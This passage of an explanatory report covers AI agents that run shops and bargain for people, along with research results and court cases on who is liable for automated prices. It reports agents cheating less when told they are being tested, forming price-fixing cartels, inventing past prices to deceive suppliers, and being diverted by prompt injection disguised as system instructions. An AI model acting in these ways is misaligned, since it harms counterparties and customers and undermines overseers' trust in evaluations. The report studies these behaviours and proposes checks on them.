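peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured this effect in a different kind of task, designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice chose that line because it had been the most revealing change of prompt in earlier work, so the size of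 the effect may not carry over to running a shop.

In Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 recalled the research paper describing the test. According to 新智元, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. This was partly right, because both are built into the simulation. Andon Labs attributed only part of the model's low score to the resulting caution.

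This problem is growing. During automated behaviour tests, Anthropic's examiners look inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested has shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of test records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. These figures do not show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse.

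So simulations could exaggerate misconduct if models treat them as harmless, or understate it if models treat them as tests of their conduct. Vending-Bench may be more likely to exaggerate it, because its prompt mentions a grade for making money but none for honesty.

### How much can a few runs show?

A simulated year is expensive to run, so Andon Labs usually tests each model on its own only five or six times. Small gaps between models' averages are therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Opus 5's average was $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, but Andon Labs put the margin of uncertainty on Opus 5's figure at about $2,100.

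The counts of cartels are uncertain too. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap as large as 9 of 12 against 4 of 12 would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs cautioned against reading too much into one evaluation. It had run 24 further simulations because the first result, in which Fable 5 started every cartel, came from only five games.

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. That is only part of the explanation, because the share of its emails that were about coordinating was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

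The finding of no price-fixing in September is based on four games. A model that colluded in a quarter of its games would have about a 32% chance of playing four without colluding. Opus 5.5's thirty or so refusals are better evidence, because they show that it recognised opportunities to collude and turned them down.

One case as clearly documented as the invented price histories is enough to show that a model can deceive a supplier without being told to. Estimating how often this will happen takes many more runs, preferably with different prompts.

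### Checking an agent's honesty from its records

A company that employs a purchasing agent could apply Andon Labs' definition of a lie to its own records. The company has the agent's emails and its suppliers' invoices, so software could hold back any email in which the agent claims a past price and compare that price with the invoices. This check would have caught the false claim about the $1.00 soda, because the real price was $1.35. The software could not check a quote supposedly received by phone, so the company might require a written record of any quote the agent uses in bargaining.

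Refunds are easier to protect. Software outside the agent's control could pay every claim that meets a written policy, up to a weekly limit, and send the rest to a person. The agent then couldn't raise its balance by refusing refunds that the policy covers. The company could also block the agent's emails to competitors, which would prevent explicit price-fixing but not tacit collusion.

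## Agents that bargain with other agents

The suppliers that Andon Labs' agents deceived were simulated, so nobody lost money. But when two agents haggle over the price of a real item, one principal loses whatever the other gains. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

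### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with a $100 budget, and the belongings they offered included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

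Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models varied or which run would count. The run that counted was one of the all-Opus runs, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

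Because the same people offered the same items each time, Anthropic could estimate how the choice of model affected an item's price.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 3% |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
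| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 38% |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each price effect was 12% to 13% of the mean. If the two effects add, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. The agents chose whom to deal with, so some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding buyers willing to pay more and sellers willing to accept less, rather than from haggling.

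Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but all except $1 of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews, and the $1 could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for tough bargaining paid 56 cents more, which could also be chance. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one played a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its owner had asked. Tough bargaining may have drawbacks that cancel its benefits. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that in an international negotiation contest for AI agents, aggressive ones sometimes won strong terms but more often failed to reach a deal.

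### Why the losers did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Complaints in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but satisfaction scores were also close. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. This sample is too small to detect a mild preference, but a strong one should have shown up.

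These participants had a better chance of noticing than a real customer would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs. A real customer sees only one, and can't tell from a $14 lamp that another agent would have paid $11.50.

A principal with a weak agent can therefore keep losing money on deals and remain content. Users will complain about a late delivery or a broken kettle, but not about a price that they don't realize is 12% too high. A company that supplies or uses such agents therefore can't treat high satisfaction scores or a lack of complaints as evidence that the agents bargain well.

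The exact figures may not carry over to other markets. The traders were volunteers from one company dealing with colleagues, and at least one told their agent that it was important to seem nice. People may check the price of a car more carefully than that of a $12 lamp, but a professional seller would have more reason than a colleague to exploit a weak agent. Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but AI companies still sell cheap models alongside expensive ones, so stronger agents will continue to bargain with weaker ones.

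Anthropic ran a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices exchanged books through their agents. When it reran the trading with other models and instructions, the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can therefore get a good price for the wrong item. In Project Deal, one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, though he was at least able to see that mistake.

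### What 3% costs over a year

Suppose a company's agent makes 200 purchases a week and pays an average of $82.40 for each, 3% more than the $80 a good negotiator would pay. Over a year, the extra $2.40 on each of 10,400 purchases adds up to almost $25,000. With a 5% profit margin, the company would need about $500,000 in additional sales to earn that back. If the gap were 12%, as in Project Deal, the annual loss would be about $100,000, although a gap that wide is less likely where suppliers publish their prices.

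By the same calculation, a company gains from a better agent that removes the whole 3% as long as that agent costs less than $2.40 extra per purchase to run.

### Taking the first offer

An agent can also overpay because it doesn't compare sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent is given a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. It searches a directory, messages the businesses' agents, receives proposals and pays for one.

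A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the requested items, and any other purchase is worth nothing:

customer's gain = value (if every requirement is met) − price paid

When a dish costs $11 on average, an agent gains its customer $12 by finding a suitable restaurant that charges $10. If the restaurant lacks the live music the customer wanted, the customer loses $10.

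When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut the total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

Agents also strongly favoured whichever business replied first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues warn that this bias would lead businesses to gain more from replying faster than from improving their prices or quality.

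Taking the first offer costs nothing if the later ones are no better, so these rates don't measure lost money. But if sellers' quotes are spread evenly between $90 and $110, the first quote averages $100 and the cheapest of three averages $95. An agent that always takes the first quote would then pay about 5% more than one that takes the cheapest of three, even if both haggle equally well.

The researchers then let some businesses lie in their descriptions. These businesses invented awards and customer reviews, claimed that rivals' food was contaminated, or inserted text disguised as system instructions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the most forceful injections sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were easy to manipulate, and prompt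 injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. These sellers had only a fixed description, whereas the journalists who talked Claudius into giving away its stock could keep trying new arguments.

Sonnet 4.5 resisted lies best, but it was also one of two models that accepted the first proposal every time in some tests. An agent that resists manipulation therefore won't necessarily compare prices. A firm could use separate software to block payment until the agent has collected three proposals or waited an hour. The market was synthetic and the agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases, so agents that can remember which sellers were expensive may do better.

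### When the stronger model gets the worse deal

To measure bargaining skill, researchers give each agent a secret limit. If the seller will accept no less than *s*, the buyer will pay no more than *b*, and they agree on a price *p*, then

buyer's share of the gain = (*b* − *p*) ÷ (*b* − *s*)

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept 47.2% of the gain from trade, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 24.3%. If a seller would accept no less than $200 for a bicycle and the buyer would pay no more than $300, those shares mean that o3 would pay $253 and Gemini $276, or 9% more. Gemini conceded fastest, yet it reached the fewest deals, 86% of those possible compared with o3's 98%.

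In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. Agents had instructions to refuse loss-making deals and check each offer against their limit, but GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of these cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar failure with older models, in which an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its owner hoped to spend $500. Software that rejects any price beyond the limit would have blocked these deals.

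Better models rarely accept deals that lose money. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, but the seller did not. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none.

Capability was a less reliable guide to which side got the larger share. When both sides used the same model, buyers kept an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Even the best Qwen model gave too much away as a seller, keeping only 27% against strong models from the other companies, while Google's kept 48%. A firm could buy a highly ranked model and still lose money by using it in the role where it bargains poorly.

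One kind of instruction that had a large effect in these negotiations told each agent how quickly its profit would shrink with delay. These figures explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. An agent can use such a figure to decide whether to refuse an offer, but an instruction to bargain hard gives it no number to work with. A principal can tell its agent to act more patient than the principal is. However, both agents in this experiment knew the stated figures, and a real counterpart may not believe a claim of patience.

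*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading models with people and found that better models did not bargain better and tended to settle near the extremes of the possible range whatever their bargaining position. The later results partly agree, since they show clear progress in avoiding losses but no simple ranking of models by how they divide gains. GPT-5.2, the OpenAI flagship that Liang and Xu tested, had several successors by late 2026.

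*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to reduce unequal bargaining by giving everyone a basic agent and certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. But two models of the same rank may still divide the gain very unequally, so a certificate would need to cover bargaining results for buying and selling separately. Developers could also restrain the stronger agent. Loupia reported in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) that in October 2026 Anthropic was asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

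### Running the same purchase through two agents

A company can find hidden losses from a weak bargaining agent by having a second agent, running on another model, negotiate for the same items in a random sample of purchases. The company takes the better deal each time, and the average difference between the two prices estimates how much the weaker agent costs it.

A few comparisons won't be enough to detect a small loss. Suppose one agent pays 3% more on average, and the gap varies from purchase to purchase with a standard deviation of 10%. After 10 purchases, the average gap is uncertain by about 3.2% (10% divided by the square root of 10), which is slightly more than the loss itself. After 100, it is uncertain by only 1%, so a 3% loss is detectable. The company with 10,400 purchases a year could get 100 comparisons by duplicating fewer than one purchase in 100.

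Sellers may object to negotiating twice for one sale, or may notice the second request and change their price. The company could instead assign each purchase to one of the two agents at random and compare the prices with a list price. This test needs more purchases because prices vary more between different purchases than between two attempts at the same one. If prices relative to list have a standard deviation of 20%, reaching the same 1% uncertainty takes about 800 purchases per agent, or eight weeks of buying.

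If two agents overpay equally, comparing their prices will show no gap. This is more likely when their models make similar mistakes. The company should therefore have a skilled human buyer negotiate some of the sampled deals, or stage test sales in which it knows both sides' price limits and can calculate the agent's share of the difference. It should also use records of ordinary deals. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents negotiate differently when the user is present, so a manager who sits in on a few deals may not see typical behaviour.

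A household that makes 30 purchases a year through an agent can't learn much from this test. Even if it duplicated every purchase, the uncertainty would be about 1.8%, too large to reliably distinguish a 3% loss from luck. A consumer organisation could run the comparison for thousands of households at once by having the popular agents buy the same goods and publishing what each one paid.

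## Who answers for a price no person chose

A principal who loses money on an automated deal may want to cancel it over the other side's objection. A court then has to decide whose mistake counts when nobody saw the price until afterwards. Judges in Singapore faced this question after two companies' programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

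The fullest account is the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also traded there itself so that customers could always find someone to trade with. For this it used a program that fetched prices from other exchanges and placed buy and sell orders. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company did about 98% of this kind of trading on the exchange.

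On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching change to this program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It should have sent Quoine an error message, but that function was off. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the old orders.

Quoine had lent ether to some customers, and its software automatically closed a borrower's position if the borrower seemed unable to repay. The software valued each position at the prices available on Quoine's own exchange. Because hardly any orders were left there, two borrowers appeared unable to repay, and the software bought ether on their behalf at the best price on offer.

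That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its software normally worked out prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for when there were too few orders. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Around midnight on 19 April, B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. The ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate. Quoine's software did not check whether the borrowers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin for one who had only 13.5. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made completed orders irreversible.

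### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine argued that the borrowers had bought the ether by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known, provided that it behaved unconscionably. The decision in Digilandmall.com, an earlier case about a mistaken price, depended on findings that each buyer had actually known of the error. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades with Quoine's borrowers as they happened.

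In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine asked the Singapore International Commercial Court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The trial judge rejected this as artificial because both sides had chosen to trade without people. He looked instead at what the programmer had known and intended.

The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its prices followed from decisions Boonen had already made. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. They also took into account anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trade. A firm that discovers a fault at an exchange and leaves its program running therefore can't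 keep the profit.

The judges accepted that Boonen had added the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He had lowered it twice, from a very high figure to 50 and then to 10. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he knew nothing about Quoine's fault. The majority also held that the borrowers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about the price, since both sides' programs had done what their owners designed them to do. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

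Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, which was clear from Boonen's email. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and denied that people who use them accept the results of an obvious breakdown. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm anyone else. Quoine had been careless, but Mance pointed out that the same breakdown could have happened without any fault, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

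Mance also thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because the programmer would have to foresee the particular fault or believe that only a mistake could ever lead to a sale at his price. The majority replied that both sides had agreed to be bound by their programs without bargaining for a right to review the results.

Mance's approach gives the fairer result in this case, but the majority's makes it easier for a trader to know whether a sale will stand. Almost anyone would see an error in a price 250 times the market rate, but reasonable traders could disagree about a price one and a half times the market rate, and a seller might have to wait for a court to learn whether it could keep the money.

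An exchange can avoid this uncertainty by putting a cancellation rule in its contract. Quoine had published a statement that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it had not given users enough notice for this to become part of their agreement. A clear term could, for example, have allowed Quoine to cancel, within a day, any trade at more than twice the average price on three named exchanges.

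### When the buyer's software recognises the error

The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A language model raises the question in a new form, because nobody chooses its prices in advance and it may recognise a mistake by itself.

Suppose a shop's agent offers $90 kettles for $9. A person who buys 100, knowing the price is an error, risks losing the deal under the rule about known mistakes. But if the person had told an AI agent to buy underpriced goods for resale, and it bought the kettles overnight, the person knew nothing about the price, even if the agent wrote in its notes that the price must be an error.

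Under the majority's approach, the shop would probably have to show that the person set up the agent to exploit mistakes. Neither Singapore judgment settles whether a model's written reasoning counts as its principal's knowledge. If it doesn't, a firm could gain by letting software make purchases that its staff could not make honestly. Low and Mik, two academics quoted by the majority, similarly worried that automation might let traders escape the rule, because a trader who is unaware of a contract can't know of any mistake in it. The majority's test catches a firm that designs its software to exploit errors but may miss one that just tells an agent to find the lowest price, while Mance's test would cover both.

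### A chatbot's promise of a refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to a chatbot on the site, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

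The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

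The ruling has limited weight as a guide to other courts. In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also based its decision on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an airline that could prove careful testing might have a better defence.

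### Why each party can blame another

Moffatt had only one company to sue. Several companies may be behind a pricing agent, each controlling only part of what it does. The table uses the example of a customer who persuades a shop's agent to sell a $90 kettle for $9.

| Party | What it controls | How it could have prevented the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How easily the model gives in to persuasion | Train the model to resist false claims |
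| Vendor of the pricing agent | The tools and default settings | Supply the agent with a price floor switched on |
| Shop | The goal, the cost data and the agent's permissions | Set a floor and test it |
| Employee who approves prices | Acceptance of a price or a batch of prices | Notice the $9 |
| Customer | What the agent hears | Tell the truth |

The sale goes through only if all five let it, so each can truthfully point to someone else who could have stopped it. The losses at Quoine happened in a similar way. One person forgot to update a program after a password change, the error message was off, the lending software had no check on borrowers' assets, and Boonen had picked a fallback far from the market price. Changing any one of these could have prevented the trades or made them much smaller.

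### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the press covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person can do the same for a machine, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", and it can happen by accident or on purpose, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. An *Observer* column of the same name gives as examples the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

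Air Canada's defence partly fits Elish's argument. The airline tried to blame the nearest person, Moffatt, who had no control over the chatbot but could, it said, have found the correct policy on another page. But the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, and the airline paid. Elish was also writing mainly about operators, whereas Moffatt was a customer.

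An employee who has to approve far more prices than anyone could check is closer to Elish's examples. Before judging whether the employee was careless, a manager should find out how many seconds the employee had for each price.

### What the rules said in late 2026

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. This rule comes from AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. In California, it alone would probably have defeated Air Canada's argument about its chatbot.

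The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences remained, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In the kettle example, the shop could not blame the agent's independence, but it could still blame the vendor, and the person suing would still have to prove their case. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

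Consumer authorities have been more direct about the responsibility of a firm that uses an agent. On 18 November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission published guidance that covers automated pricing software, including tools bought from another company. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) quotes the commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, as saying, "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility." The guidance explains how existing fair trading and competition law applies and creates no new law.

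Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took the same position in March. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A customer charged the wrong price therefore does not need to work out which of the five parties caused it. The shop answers to the customer, and can then try to recover the money from its vendor. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

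In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also holds companies liable for their agents under consumer protection law, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

### When a customer's own agent buys badly

These rules deal mainly with businesses that use agents to serve customers, and much less with people whose own agents make bad purchases. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) described the question of who is liable when an agent harms consumers as "wide open". Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (October 2026) called the legal protections "murky".

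Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of an agent told to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. It misreads the instructions, makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything. Lichtenberg writes that nobody has to repay the customer. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that providers and regulators agree that customers bear the losses when agents trade on their brokerage accounts.

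Customers sometimes have a remedy. British regulators say that existing law applies to personal agents, so a customer's chance of a remedy in Britain probably depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Whom the customer could ask | Likely prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The goods were faulty or the shop misdescribed them | The shop | Good, as with any other purchase |
| The agent ordered the wrong item online | The shop | Good if the customer has a right to cancel or the shop accepts returns |
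| The provider exaggerated what the agent could do | The provider | Possible, if the claim misled the customer |
| The agent spent more than the customer allowed | The provider or the payment company | Unclear |
| The agent paid $119 for shoes that cost $80 elsewhere | Nobody obvious | Poor |

The third row rests on a statement that the CMA (2026) published on 24 November, the day Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain. Providers must describe such products clearly, include all key information and offer fair terms. The CMA had earlier said that an AI service that recommends the cheapest deals, for example, should disclose how much of the market it has searched. A customer who overpaid for shoes might therefore have a claim if the provider had promised to check every shop.

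The CMA and three other British regulators work together on personal agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to these agents, and on 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter telling ministers what it expects of firms that launch them.

The approval step in Muse and ChatGPT Wallet could weaken a customer's claim, because if the customer confirms the $119, the provider can reply that the customer agreed to the price. The customer then becomes the nearest human in Elish's sense, with the formal power to stop the purchase but too little information to use it.

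### Who should pay

Under strict liability, the firm that deploys an agent would pay for any harm the agent causes, however careful the firm had been. Suppose a shop's agent overcharges customers by $10,000 a year, a few dollars at a time, and checking its prices would cost $1,000 and prevent most of the overcharges. A shop that must refund every overcharge will pay for the checking. If customers first have to prove that the shop was careless, as Moffatt did, most won't bother over a few dollars, and the shop may decide not to check.

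Strict liability for the deployer works less well when only the developer can fix the problem. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same model, and a flaw in it costs each shop's customers $300 a year, or $3 million in total. The developer could fix it for $1 million. If the shops pay for all the harm, the developer has a reason to act only if the shops can threaten to leave or demand compensation. If the developer pays half, the fix saves it $1.5 million in the first year. If it pays a quarter, the fix saves it only $750,000 that year, so it might wait.

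When liability is shared, the more a developer pays for shops' mistakes, the less reason the shops have to be careful, and the developer can't see whether each shop has set a price floor. AB 316 lets defendants present evidence of one another's fault, so courts can divide the blame case by case, but the companies won't know their shares in advance.

Liability can also discourage useful automation. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, objected in 2024 when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He warned that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool could discourage innovation. His objection concerned developers, so it is consistent with holding a company liable for the agents it uses itself.

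The risk is greatest when the law is stricter on software than on people. Suppose a clerk's wrong prices cost customers $15,000 a year, and an agent would reduce this to $10,000. If the shop must pay for all the agent's errors but only for the $2,000 of the clerk's that were careless, switching to the agent raises its bill by $8,000 even though customers lose less. The shop will keep the clerk unless the agent saves it more than $8,000 in other ways. The CMA's principle that the same rules apply to employees and agents largely avoids this problem.

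### The records an inquiry would need

Whichever rule applies, someone has to find out what goal the software had, which limits were in force, who could stop it, and who received a warning.

| Record | Quoine and B2C2 | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Boonen explained in court why he chose the fallback price | The airline gave no information about the chatbot |
| Limits | The software had no check on borrowers' assets | The airline gave no evidence of any |
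| Who could stop it | Nobody was watching at midnight; Quoine acted the next day | Unknown, though the airline later said it had noted the error so that it could update the chatbot |
| Who received a warning | Nobody before the trades, because the error message was off; Boonen's email shows when B2C2 noticed | Moffatt's emails show when the airline learned of the error |

The best evidence against Air Canada was Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which few customers would think to take. Much of the Quoine case depended on a programmer's memory of why he had chosen a number, and the judges believed him. A dated note beside the number in the code would have been stronger evidence.

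A record of a warning is useful only if it also shows who was supposed to respond. Knight Capital had 97 warning emails, but staff generally did not read them. Even good records may never lead to a public answer about who was responsible, because companies often settle, as Zillow did with its investors and RealPage did with the government.

An AI agent needs more detailed records than B2C2's program did. The program would produce the same prices if it were run again on the same orders, but a language model might not. The firm would have to keep the exact prompt, the model version, the agent's permissions, and everything the agent read and did before it set the price. The firm should store these records where the agent can't change them, because agents lose track of their own notes, as Luna did with the staff policy it had written.

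Missing records can hurt the firm that should have kept them. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because the airline didn't produce the text. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline. A court may make the same assumption about a shop that can't show what limits its agent had.
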